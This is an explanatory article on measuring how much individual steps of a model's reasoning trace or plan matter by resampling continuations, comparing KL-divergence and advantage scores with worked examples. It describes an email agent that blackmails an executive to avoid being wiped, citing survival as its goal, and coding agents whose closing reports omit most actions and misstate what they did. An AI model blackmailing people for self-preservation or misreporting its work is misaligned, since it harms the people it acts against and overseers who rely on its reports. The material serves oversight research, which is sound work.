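# Measuring how much each step of a plan or reasoning trace matters by resampling

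## What does it mean to say that one step mattered?

The importance of a step is how much that step in a language model's written reasoning changes the result the model reaches. A language model is a program that continues text, and many current models write at length before they answer. They restate the question, plan, calculate, revise and check. The text between the question and the answer, including any plan, is the trace. A step is one unit of the trace, usually a sentence, a paragraph or a listed item. Researchers estimate a step's importance by resampling. They have the model write the rest of the text many times from each of two points, just before the step and just after it, and compare the results of the two sets.

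### One prompt, many traces

A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different traces on different runs.

Most of the differences are only in wording, but a few change everything after them. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, give the example of a model asked to name the British head of state. It names Queen Elizabeth if it has written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. Once the year is written, the name follows almost automatically. Anyone who looked only at the last few words would see a very confident model and miss the earlier point at which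 the answer was still open.

We will use a coding agent, meaning a model that can open files and run commands, as a running example. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that repair software under a four-step plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch. Suppose an agent writes this plan itself before it opens any file. The trace it writes is the base trace, whose steps we want to examine. A prefix is the question together with the trace up to a given point, so the prefix just before "reproduce" contains the bug report and the "navigate" step. A rollout is one fresh continuation from a prefix, run to a final outcome. In some rollouts from that prefix, the agent will again propose to reproduce the bug, while in others it will go straight to patching.

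In this example, each rollout ends in a patch that works or one that does not. The outcome distribution for a prefix is the share of its rollouts that end each way. Suppose 55 of 100 rollouts from just before "reproduce" end in a working patch, and 80 of 100 from just after it (the figures are invented). Writing that step then raised the chance of success by about 25 percentage points. The baseline of 55 depends on what the model would otherwise have written there, which is rarely nothing, so a step's importance is always relative to the model's own alternatives.

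### Why reading and checking are not enough

Suppose a person reviews the four-step plan and approves it. The reviewer would like to know which steps the result depends on. If it depends on "reproduce", that step deserves the closest reading. If "validate" makes no difference to whether a bad patch goes out, a reviewer who approved the plan because it included validation was wrong to be reassured by that step.

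Careful reading does not supply this information. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces of two reasoning models solving grade-school arithmetic problems. For each of 50 questions, participants saw one marked sentence and four earlier sentences. They had to pick the earlier sentence whose deletion would make the model write something different at the marked spot, and as a hint they saw what the model wrote instead. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the answer they agreed on was right 40% of the time. Accuracy was 38% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 21%, below chance, on traces from Qwen3-32B.

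That experiment concerns the influence of one sentence on another. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of influence on the final answer, taken from a trace on a competition geometry problem. Two sentences in the trace look equally important on the page. In each, the model raises the possibility that it has made a mistake, in one case in the problem setup and in the other in the coordinates of a point A. The sentence about the setup did not change the probability of the model's eventual answer, while the sentence about point A revealed a sign error and raised that probability from about 52% to about 94%.

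Checking that the agent's actions match the plan fails for another reason. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan from the agents' instructions, the agents still followed much of it. Most runs with Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order. An agent's actions may therefore match an approved plan exactly even though the plan had no effect on them. A poor match does not prove the plan irrelevant either. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan poorly when given one, yet it fixed substantially fewer bugs without it.

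A reviewer who relies on the agent's closing report instead of the log of its actions is even worse off. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared stated plans, action logs and closing reports in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned only about one in eleven actions, whether or not a human later had to correct the work. As the agents' actions moved further from the stated plan, the reports reflected the plan more.

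### Correlation and influence

Collecting many traces and checking which sentences go with which results can mislead us about which steps mattered. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show this in *Thought Branches* with a case of résumé screening. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They kept eight prompts on which the decision varied from run to run, because resampling has nothing to measure when the decision is always the same. On average, the decision was "yes" in 46% of runs. They put several candidate names on each résumé, generated 500 traces for each version, and continued every trace once from each of its sentences.

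When a reasoning trace contains the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the final answer is "no" 99% of the time. The sentence predicts the answer almost perfectly but has very little causal effect, because the earlier text has already made "no" almost certain. Rollouts from just before the sentence end in "no" about as often as rollouts from just after it. By contrast, remarks that the candidate's previous job was more senior than the opening are among the sentences that most strongly push the decision towards "no", since the share of "yes" answers falls once the model has written them.

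The raw correlation is misleading because the closing sentence and the decision have a common cause, the earlier text. Resampling deals with this by holding the prefix fixed. Both sets of rollouts share every word up to the step, so whatever the earlier text contributes is present in both. A randomised trial uses the same logic. The order of the text is no substitute for this comparison. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) warn that writing the trace before the answer does not make it a cause of the answer.

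### Total and direct effects

Even a causal question about a step has more than one answer, depending on what happens to the text after it. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, dating from 2001) gives the standard account, and one of its examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between treated and untreated patients when all of them take aspirin as they please. The direct effect is the difference when everyone takes the same amount of aspirin.

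A step in a trace can affect the outcome through the later steps it leads to. For example, "Reproduce the bug" leads the agent to write a test, the test produces an error message, and the message points to a file. Resampling regenerates everything after the step, so it measures the step's total effect, including the effect through these later steps. To isolate the direct effect, one has to remove only the step, keep the later text fixed, and see whether what follows changes. It may hardly change, because the test and the error message are still in the context.

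Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, tried both approaches on the same 20 traces from hard mathematics problems. To measure a sentence's direct effect, they suppressed the model's attention to it. Attention is the internal mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text. For pairs of sentences, these scores correlated positively with the resampling scores in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where less text lies between cause and effect. Sampling noise accounts for some of the weakness, and one would expect the rest because the two methods measure different quantities. The deletion test of Levy and colleagues also targets direct effects, which is one reason not to treat its 29% as the rate at which readers would find the steps that matter for an outcome.

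Someone deciding whether to cut a step from a plan needs to know its total effect, because cutting the step also removes whatever it would have prompted. Other purposes call for other measures. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels: how the model's internal representation of one thought affects that of a later thought, how a step shifts the distribution over possible continuations, and how much each step contributed to the exact wording of one particular trace. Resampling measures the second. Their own method measures the third by deleting earlier steps and recording how far the probability of the existing later text falls. This suits a user who wants an explanation of a particular trace, but it doesn't estimate how often the model would have reached a different result.

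### Influence, correctness and faithfulness

A step can be influential and wrong. Bigelow and colleagues studied GPT-3.5's response to a trivia question whose correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney. Early in the response, Tunney was the most likely final answer, but at the 34th token the outcome distribution collapsed onto the incorrect answer, Mia Sara. An importance score would rightly flag that token, but a high score would not mean that the reasoning there was good.

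A step can also be correct, even logically required, and have no measured influence. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a compound true-or-false expression and can reach the right answer from any point in its trace. Some line has to evaluate the inner part of the expression. But if the model restarts from just before that line, it still gets the answer right, so the line doesn't change the probability of any answer. Du and colleagues argue that zero is the right score because the step adds nothing to what one could already predict. An overseer may still reasonably care that the calculation is indispensable, but measuring that requires a comparison with traces in which the calculation never appears in any form.

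Influence is also separate from faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues call a trace faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. Macar and colleagues point out that text can affect a model's behaviour without giving a straightforward account of the model's internals. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) measured a related difference, between the effects of changing a model's text and changing its internal activations. They gave Qwen3-4B puzzles in which it had to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names, writing down each intermediate name. In 88.2% of cases, overwriting one of the written names switched the final answer to the one that the new name implied. In a second test, they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activations at that spot with those from a run with a different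 name. The answer then switched in 76.9% of cases.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the model's internal representation of the step. Part of the gap may come from the substitution technique, because even substituting the activations of the original fact in the prompt switched the answer only 83% of the time. The puzzles are artificial and the model is small, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary reasoning. Even so, a resampling score also measures the effect of changing text, so it can show that a sentence changed what the model went on to do, but not what computation the model performed.

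### From forced answers to advantage

The present measures grew out of a simpler test. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut traces off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. On three sets of school science questions, the trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time, and on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, more than 60% of the time. However, forced answers undervalue any step whose effect comes late. Bogdan and colleagues observe that if a necessary sentence reliably appears near the end, every answer forced before it will be poor, even if earlier steps led to that sentence. In 2024 Bigelow and colleagues instead let the model continue to the end, resampling from alternatives at single tokens. The following year Bogdan and colleagues resampled sentences in the much longer traces of reasoning models, with 100 rollouts per sentence, and Macar and colleagues extended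 the approach from mathematics to decisions such as the résumé screening. In 2026 Du and colleagues proposed scoring a step by its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning that here means the change in the probability of one chosen outcome when the model adds the step. They note that earlier work on training had used an equivalent score with only eight rollouts per step. Unlike a measure of how far two distributions differ, advantage has a sign, so it shows whether a step moved the model towards the chosen outcome or away from it.

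## How is a step's influence measured by resampling?

Every resampling measure uses one set of rollouts started just before a step, another started just after it, and a record of how each rollout ended. The measures differ in how they compare the two sets and in which rollouts they count.

### Collecting the rollouts

The researcher splits one base trace into steps. Bogdan and colleagues split at sentences, while Du and colleagues split at blank lines. To sample outcomes without the original step, the researcher gives the model the question and the part of the trace before the step, and the model continues until it reaches an outcome. To sample outcomes with the step, the researcher adds it to that text word for word, and the model continues in the same way. Bogdan and colleagues collected 100 of these continuations, or rollouts, from each point, and Du and colleagues collected 50.

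Rollouts depend on the model's sampling settings. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. Bogdan and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and Macar and colleagues used 0.7, both with a top-p of 0.95. An importance score therefore applies only to the model and settings used to measure it. For example, at a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, so it would reproduce its own trace from any prefix and every step would score zero.

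The researcher also has to decide what counts as an outcome. A program can compare final answers to a mathematics problem or run a project's tests on a coding agent's work. When Macar and colleagues studied an email agent that sometimes resorts to blackmail, they had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, sort each response into one of six categories, from accepting a shutdown to explicit blackmail. This choice limits which effects the score can measure. If the only outcomes are "patch works" and "patch fails", a step that makes the patch twice as long without changing whether it works has no measured importance.

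The last part of a trace usually doesn't need measuring. Bogdan and colleagues ignored sentences after the point where more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer, and Du and colleagues dropped the step that states the final answer and everything after it.

In one problem from Bogdan and colleagues, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five base-16 digits takes four binary digits, which would give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first. The calculation that yields 19 comes only in sentences 34 to 41, so forcing an answer right after sentence 13 misses that sentence's effect.

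Neighbouring steps can share rollouts. The rollouts that start just after step 4 also start just before step 5, so they are the "with" side for step 4 and the "without" side for step 5. A trace with n steps therefore needs n + 1 batches instead of 2n. The traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences. Measuring every sentence of a trace that long with 100 rollouts per batch takes 14,500 rollouts with sharing and 28,800 without. Sharing also links the errors of neighbouring scores. If a batch contains too many successes by luck, the step before it looks more helpful than it is, and the step after it looks less helpful than it is.

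### Resampling importance

Bogdan and colleagues compare the two outcome distributions by their KL divergence and call the result resampling importance. For each possible answer, take its share on the "without" side and multiply it by the logarithm of the ratio between its "without" share and its "with" share. Then add up the results:

resampling importance = Σ p(without) × ln[p(without) / p(with)]

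Take the coding agent from the previous section, with rounder invented figures. Half of the rollouts from just before "reproduce the bug" end in a working patch, and 90% of the rollouts from just after it do. The calculation is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The advantage of the same step is simply 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

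KL divergence isn't symmetric. Swapping the two distributions changes the result for the same figures from 0.51 nats to 0.37. Bogdan et al. and Macar et al. both put the "without" distribution first, so their scores are comparable only with those from studies that do the same.

A more practical problem arises when an answer appears in the rollouts without the step but never in those with it. The formula then divides by zero, making the divergence infinite. This happens easily with 50 or 100 rollouts, and it happens at the most decisive steps. The usual fix is to add a small number to every count, but the score then depends on that number. Suppose 50 of 100 rollouts succeed without a step and all 100 succeed with it. With the same data, adding 1 to each count gives 1.6 nats, while adding 0.1 gives 2.8.

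KL divergence also gives much more weight to a change near certainty than to the same change in the middle of the range. A rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% scores 0.005 nats, while a rise from 94% to 99% scores 0.059, almost twelve times as much. This is somewhat reasonable, since the second change removes five sixths of the remaining failures. But ranking steps by KL divergence can produce a different order from ranking them by percentage points, even when there are only two outcomes.

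### Advantage

Du and colleagues define importance with three quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if it ends in the chosen outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The value V of a prefix is the probability that a rollout from it earns the reward. The Q-value, Q, is the same probability once the model has added a particular step. The advantage is the difference:

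advantage = Q − V

The estimate of a step's influence is the share of rollouts that succeed with the step minus the share that succeed without it. This score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means the step did no better or worse than the model's average continuation at that point.

The researcher still has to choose which outcome to measure. Correctness-based advantage uses the correct answer, while self-advantage uses the answer the base trace reached, whether right or wrong. Self-advantage is therefore suited to finding what produced the behaviour that occurred.

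Self-advantage and correctness-based advantage are identical when a trace ends correctly, but can differ when it ends wrongly. If an agent's patch either works or fails and the base trace ended in failure, a step with a self-advantage of 0.3 has a correctness-based advantage of −0.3. With more than two possible answers, the scores need not be opposites. Suppose a step raises the share of rollouts that give the trace's own wrong answer from 30% to 70%, and only the share giving other wrong answers falls. Its self-advantage is 0.4 and its correctness-based advantage is zero. When Du and colleagues looked for steps that they could confidently say had shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points, they found 7,563 using self-advantage and 3,600 using correctness.

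Because neighbouring steps share rollouts, the advantage of a paragraph is the sum of the advantages of its sentences, and the advantages of all steps in a trace sum to the difference between the last value and the first. Cutting a trace into finer steps therefore doesn't change the total. KL divergences don't add up this way. If one sentence raises the success rate from 50% to 90% and the next lowers it to 50% again, their combined advantage is zero, which correctly reflects the lack of net change. Their KL scores are 0.51 and 0.37, but the KL divergence for the pair as a single step is zero. Adding the KL scores therefore overstates the net change, while the total advantage doesn't show that the success rate rose and fell in between.

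Advantages also work well when averaged over many traces. In the résumé experiment, Macar and colleagues continued each trace only once from each sentence, which is too little to score any single sentence. They replaced names and pronouns with neutral words, grouped the sentences about each résumé into 32 clusters of similar meaning, and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions within each cluster. With one rollout on each side, each change is −1, 0 or 1, but the errors cancel over many traces. Averaging the KL divergence would not be useful, because between two single rollouts it is either zero or infinite. For one résumé, the remark "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the "yes" rate by 7.5 percentage points. For another, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered it by 5.9 points. Most of the other effects Macar and colleagues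 list are below four points.

Researchers who train models use the same quantity to assign credit or blame to parts of a successful or failed attempt. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two such methods. VinePPO samples continuations at the boundaries between reasoning steps, and SPO samples them at the boundaries between segments of a trace. The paper's own method, PROVER, has a judge model compare several attempts and pick one segment that may have been decisive. It then estimates that segment's advantage by sampling only at its two ends.

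### When the model writes the same step again

The "without" rollouts often still contain the step under study. If the bug report makes a failing test the obvious next step, the agent will propose one in most rollouts, whether or not the researcher kept the original sentence. The two outcome distributions will then be nearly equal, even if agents that skip the test usually fail.

Bogdan and colleagues deal with this by filtering the "without" side. They convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers from a small language model trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. They then measure the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original sentence and its replacement, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower as they diverge. They count the replacement as different in meaning, and keep the rollout, if the similarity is below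 0.8. Counterfactual importance is the KL divergence between the outcomes of the kept rollouts and the outcomes of all rollouts on the "with" side.

The cutoff of 0.8 is the median similarity between original and replacement sentences in their data. Macar and colleagues also cut at the median, using a different embedding model. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, although the share for a single sentence can range from none to all. A median is convenient, but it doesn't establish whether two sentences mean the same thing. If a model mostly paraphrased itself, the median would be high and some close paraphrases would count as different. Embeddings can also make different sentences seem too similar, since two sentences that differ only in a number may have similar embeddings but lead to different answers.

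A little algebra shows how much the filter changes. Let Q be the success rate with the original step, as before, and let D be the success rate when the model writes something different in meaning. Let q be the share of regenerated steps that repeat the original meaning, and assume that a repeat works exactly as well as the original. The success rate on the unfiltered "without" side is then a mixture:

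V = qQ + (1 − q)D

Subtracting this from Q gives

advantage = Q − V = (1 − q)(Q − D)

Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time after "reproduce the bug" and 40% of the time after a different step, and that 80% of regenerated plans also propose reproducing the bug. The difference in success rate between the original step and a different one is 0.5. But the success rate across all regenerated plans, without filtering, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the original step's advantage is only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

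Repeats reduce the KL score more than the advantage. For the same figures, counterfactual importance is 0.75 nats and resampling importance is 0.044 nats, a reduction by a factor of 17, compared with a factor of 5 for the advantage. Bogdan and colleagues warn that resampling importance may instead overestimate steps that the model keeps rewriting in similar form. With exact probabilities, this cannot happen if repeats have the same effect as the original, because mixing in outcomes identical to those on the "with" side can only bring the two distributions closer together. An overestimate would have to come from sampling noise or from repeats that behave differently from the original.

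Du and colleagues prove a closely related result in an appendix. They define leave-one-out advantage as the gap between a step and the average of all other steps that the model might have written in its place, weighted by how likely each is. It equals the ordinary advantage divided by one minus the probability of the original step:

leave-one-out advantage = advantage / (1 − probability of the step)

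This is the formula above, solved for the gap, but with a different rule for what counts as the same step. Their proof counts two steps as the same only if the text is identical. It needs no assumption about repeats, since identical text leads to identical chances afterwards. But a model rarely writes a long sentence twice word for word. If it does so 1% of the time, an advantage of 0.1 becomes a leave-one-out advantage of 0.101, so the correction changes almost nothing. Recovering the gap of 0.5 requires grouping steps by meaning. Du and colleagues did not test the measure empirically, because it is difficult to judge whether two steps differ without relying on exact matching.

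Grouping by meaning brings back the assumption that repeats work as well as the original, and small departures from that assumption can distort the estimated gap. Suppose rewordings of "reproduce the bug" lead to success 85% of the time instead of 90%. The unfiltered success rate drops to 0.76 and the advantage rises to 0.14. Dividing by 0.2 now gives a gap of 0.7, although the true gap is still 0.5. When repeats are common, computing the gap directly from the rollouts that pass the filter is safer than dividing an advantage by a small number.

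### The dispute over KL divergence and filtering

Du and colleagues object that KL divergence has no sign. A score of 0.51 nats could come from a step that made a correct answer more likely or from one that made it less likely. Bogdan and colleagues plot the share of correct rollouts when they display a trace, because they find it more intuitive, but use KL divergence for the analysis.

The other objection is that shifts among answers of no interest can inflate the divergence. Suppose half of the rollouts are correct both with and without a step, and the rest are split between two wrong answers. Adding the step changes the wrong answers' shares from 40% and 10% of all rollouts to 10% and 40%. The correctness-based advantage is zero, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats, nearly as much as for the step that raised success from 50% to 90%.

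How much this matters depends on the outcomes. In a mathematics problem, a shift from one wrong answer to another is usually unimportant. In the blackmail experiments, the categories include veiled threats and whistleblowing, and an overseer would want to know about a step that turns a veiled threat into a report to the board. An advantage score for explicit blackmail alone wouldn't show this change. KL divergence is useful for finding such steps when the researcher doesn't know in advance which outcome to watch. Once the outcome is known, the researcher can merge all the others into a single category, which removes the inflation, and use the difference in shares to see the direction of the effect. With only two outcomes, KL divergence adds little to advantage. Macar and colleagues used the signed difference for the résumés because that decision was yes or no.

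Du and colleagues point out that the filter leaves almost no "different" rollouts when the model nearly always writes the same thing, which makes the estimate very noisy. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give fewer than ten surviving rollouts as an example of too few. If 80% of regenerated steps are repeats, 100 rollouts leave about 20 that count, and 50 leave about 10. At 95%, 100 rollouts leave about five. The filter therefore works worst where it is most needed, on steps the model almost always writes. If every regenerated step is a repeat, the advantage is zero and counterfactual importance is undefined.

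Du and colleagues accept a low score for such steps, as they do for the calculation in the true-or-false expression. A low score is reasonable for judging which step in this trace settled the outcome, which the advantage of 0.1 measures in the example. A reviewer who wants to know how badly things would go if the agent skipped the reproduction test needs the gap of 0.5 instead. Because the two numbers measure different things, neither corrects the other, and anyone reporting a score for an important step would do best to give both, along with the share of repeats and the number of rollouts that passed the filter. Even the gap can be too small, because the filter checks only the sentence at that position, and the model may write the missing content later in the rollout.

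### The effect of one step on another

The same rollouts can show how a step affects later steps. Bogdan and colleagues ask how much likelier a given later sentence becomes when the earlier one is present:

importance of i for j = P(j appears, with step i) − P(j appears, with a different step in place of i)

Researchers search each rollout for the sentence most similar to the later sentence and count it as an appearance if the similarity is at least 0.8. The score is positive if the earlier sentence makes the later one more likely and negative if it makes the later one less likely. If the researchers saved the full text of the rollouts, they can score every pair of sentences without further sampling, which gives more than 10,000 pairs for a trace of 144 sentences.

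Their worked example is a trace that reaches the wrong answer to the question of how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. An early planning sentence, which proposes counting the 4s in the units place across all page numbers, raises by 0.39 the probability that the model later writes "Starting with the 4's". Further on, the model subtracts 98 from 187 and gets 89. That sentence raises the probability of "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24, and this doubt in turn raises the probability of going through each step again by 0.32. By contrast, the sentence that totals the model's counts of the digit 4 lowers the probability of a later recheck of the hundreds place by 0.22.

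Such scores help explain how a step comes to have a large effect on the outcome. For instance, a plan item may matter because it leads to a particular test, which may in turn lead to the right file. But the scores measure total effects, so they do not show whether the earlier sentence acted directly or through the sentences in between.

### Why the replacement should come from the model

A researcher could choose the replacement instead of sampling it. The simplest choice is to delete the step and keep the rest of the trace. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from several experiments that altered or deleted one step at a time and left the others intact. The paper attributes these results to redundancy, because the model can recover the correct answer from the other steps even when the altered step is important.

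Regenerating the later text solves that problem, but the choice of replacement still matters. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a corrupted or incompatible alternative, lets the model continue from there many times, and gives the step a high score if the continuations repeatedly fail. Suppose we replace the coding agent's step "reproduce the bug" with a false statement that the bug is in the payment module. If the agent then fails, we learn that the false statement did harm, but not that the original step was any better than what the agent would otherwise have written. The method measures how well a trace recovers from an error, but a harmless step can score highly if its replacement is bad enough.

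Macar and colleagues tested the choice of replacement directly. They call a new sentence on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. Most of their comparison uses a scenario in which a fictional company's email agent learns that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the agent at five o'clock. In some traces, the agent decides to blackmail the executive. They also used a whistleblowing scenario. The sentences they inserted into the traces were ones that might deter the agent. Each expressed an alternative option, a consequence, doubt, an ethical consideration, a pause or a question about the current approach.

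The sentences came from four sources. The researchers wrote some by hand, took some from another model's traces, and took others from the same model's traces at other points. For the fourth source, the on-policy version, they had the model generate candidate sentences from the actual prefix and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. They inserted the sentences at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance.

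To judge the immediate effect, they looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion. "No effect" means the model carried on as if the inserted sentence were not there, "acknowledged" means it referred to the sentence but continued with the same approach, and "plan shift" means it substantially changed its approach.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | Acknowledged: blackmail | Acknowledged: whistleblowing | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing |
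|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 10.7% | 7.5% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 5.5% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In both the blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, the model ignored resampled sentences about half as often as the next best kind. Resampled sentences also shifted the plan more than handwritten ones did, but the difference was smaller, at less than three percentage points for blackmail and about nine for whistleblowing.

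The methods differ more clearly in their effect on the final decision. Off-policy insertions usually barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing, whereas resampled sentences had substantially larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour completely. More than 60% of the off-policy insertions had shifted the plan in the nearby text, so most of those shifts either faded or left the decision unchanged. Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they inserted sentences at random positions.

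Their examples suggest why. In one trace, the model writes that only the executive can start the wipe and that his passcode is necessary. After the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this", it continues with details of the executive's keycard. In another, the model writes that the executive's lover might have the passcode. It then generates the sentence "However, that's speculative" and moves on to the option of writing to the board instead. The generated objection refers to the idea just before it, while the handwritten doubt could appear anywhere in a trace.

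The advantage of resampled sentences must lie in their wording and its fit with the context, because a language model's next words depend only on the text before them, not on who wrote it. Fit also involves more than the probability of individual tokens. Macar and colleagues had an agent construct insertions with access to those probabilities, and they were still less effective than resampled sentences. Part of the difference may come from where the sentences appear. A person can insert a doubt about blackmail anywhere, but a model can generate one only where doubt is a plausible continuation, and its decision may be easier to change at those points.

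The result was less favourable to resampling on mathematics problems. The model ignored 32.3% of resampled insertions, the highest share of the four, and only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Handwritten sentences also produced more plan shifts, 64.7% against 55.1%. Resampled sentences still had a larger average local effect, 3.84 against 3.49 on a separate scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a change of strategy does. In the abstract of the conference version, they accordingly claim only for decision-making tasks that off-policy effects are small and unstable.

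Replacements should be on-policy whether or not that makes their effects larger, because an importance score compares a step with what the model would otherwise have done, and only the model's own samples show that. The same model should also write the text after the replacement. Du and colleagues note that an earlier method for scoring steps during training had a different model complete the traces, which works only if a prefix is equally promising for both models. A stronger model might recover from a step that would have made the original agent fail, and that step would then look harmless.

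## What if the removed step comes back, or another step could do its work?

A step can get a low importance score because it had no effect, because the model wrote the same thing again a few lines later, or because the model reached the same outcome by another route. In each case, the rollouts without the step end much like the rollouts with it.

One small example is the true-or-false expression from Du and colleagues, in which a logically required line has an advantage of zero. Suppose the expression is "(True or False) and (not False)", and the line evaluates the first bracket.

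The zero doesn't show how the model recovers when it restarts from just before that line. It may write the same line immediately, in which case the meaning filter from the previous section discards the rollout. It may start with the second bracket and, two lines later, return to the first. The filter checks only the first new sentence, so it would keep this rollout as an example of reasoning without the step, even though the step appears later. Or the model may work out the first bracket without writing anything down, in which case the written line was unnecessary.

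Recovery of some kind is common. Leo Gao measured it in an Alignment Forum post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* (2023). Gao had models solve grade-school arithmetic problems and kept the traces that reached the correct answer. In each trace, Gao changed one random number by at most three, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. A model that strictly followed its own text would carry the error through to the answer. GPT-4 still answered correctly 68% of the time, and GPT-3.5 33% of the time. On the problems that GPT-4 could solve only by writing out its reasoning, it still answered correctly 65% of the time.

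One speculative explanation in the discussion of the post is that the model treats the wrong number as a typo and continues with the number it expected. If so, the number matters a lot, but the model can reconstruct it from the question and the earlier text.

### Removing a step until it stays away

Macar and colleagues deal with a returning step by removing it again each time. They call the number of removals the step's resilience. For one sentence, the procedure is:

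1. Cut the base trace just before the sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
2. Use embeddings to compare every new sentence with the original one, and find the closest match.
3. If the similarity of that match is above a threshold, add one to the count, cut the new trace just before the matching sentence, and have the model continue from there.
4. Repeat until the closest match falls below the threshold or the count reaches a preset maximum.

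Suppose a researcher removes "reproduce the bug" from the coding agent's trace. The agent reads the parser instead, then writes "I should confirm this with a failing test". The count goes up to one. The researcher regenerates the trace from just before that sentence. If the agent now patches the parser and never mentions a test, the resilience is one. If the content returns in each continuation with the same probability r, the count averages r / (1 − r), which is 1 when r is 50%, 4 when it is 80% and 19 when it is 95%.

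Two details of the procedure affect the count. The threshold is the median similarity, and the best match among 60 new sentences is more likely to pass it than a single replacement is. A sentence near the start of a long trace may therefore seem resilient partly because a lot of text follows it. The procedure also cuts at the closest match, which may not be the first. If the agent mentions a test twice and the second mention is closer in wording to the original, the first mention stays in the trace. Cutting at the first sentence above the threshold would avoid this.

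### Comparing with traces that never contain the step

A resilient step isn't necessarily important. An agent might write "let me look at the file again" in almost every continuation without any effect on the patch. To measure a step's effect, Macar and colleagues define counterfactual++ importance as the KL divergence between outcomes in rollouts where the sentence's content never appears after the cut and outcomes in rollouts that keep the sentence. Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only that the first replacement sentence differ in meaning.

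In the previous section's example, the agent succeeded 90% of the time after "reproduce the bug" and 40% of the time after a different step. Suppose that in half of the rollouts with a different step, the agent still writes a failing test later and succeeds 70% of the time. In the other half, it never writes one and succeeds 10% of the time, which brings the average to 40%. Counterfactual importance compares 40% with 90% and gives 0.75 nats, while counterfactual++ compares 10% with 90% and gives 1.76 nats.

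### The blackmail study

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to the email agent that faces deletion at five o'clock and knows about an executive's affair. They wanted to know whether writing sentences like "My primary goal is survival" makes the agent more likely to blackmail the executive. When blackmail follows such a sentence, readers naturally take the sentence as the motive.

They used four reasoning models: Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528. For each model, they generated 20 base traces that led to blackmail and collected 100 rollouts for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each sentence by its function. The main labels were situation assessment, urgency, leverage identification, self-preservation, plan generation and action execution. For example, a sentence about the executive's affair counts as leverage, and a proposal to threaten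 him with exposure counts as a plan.

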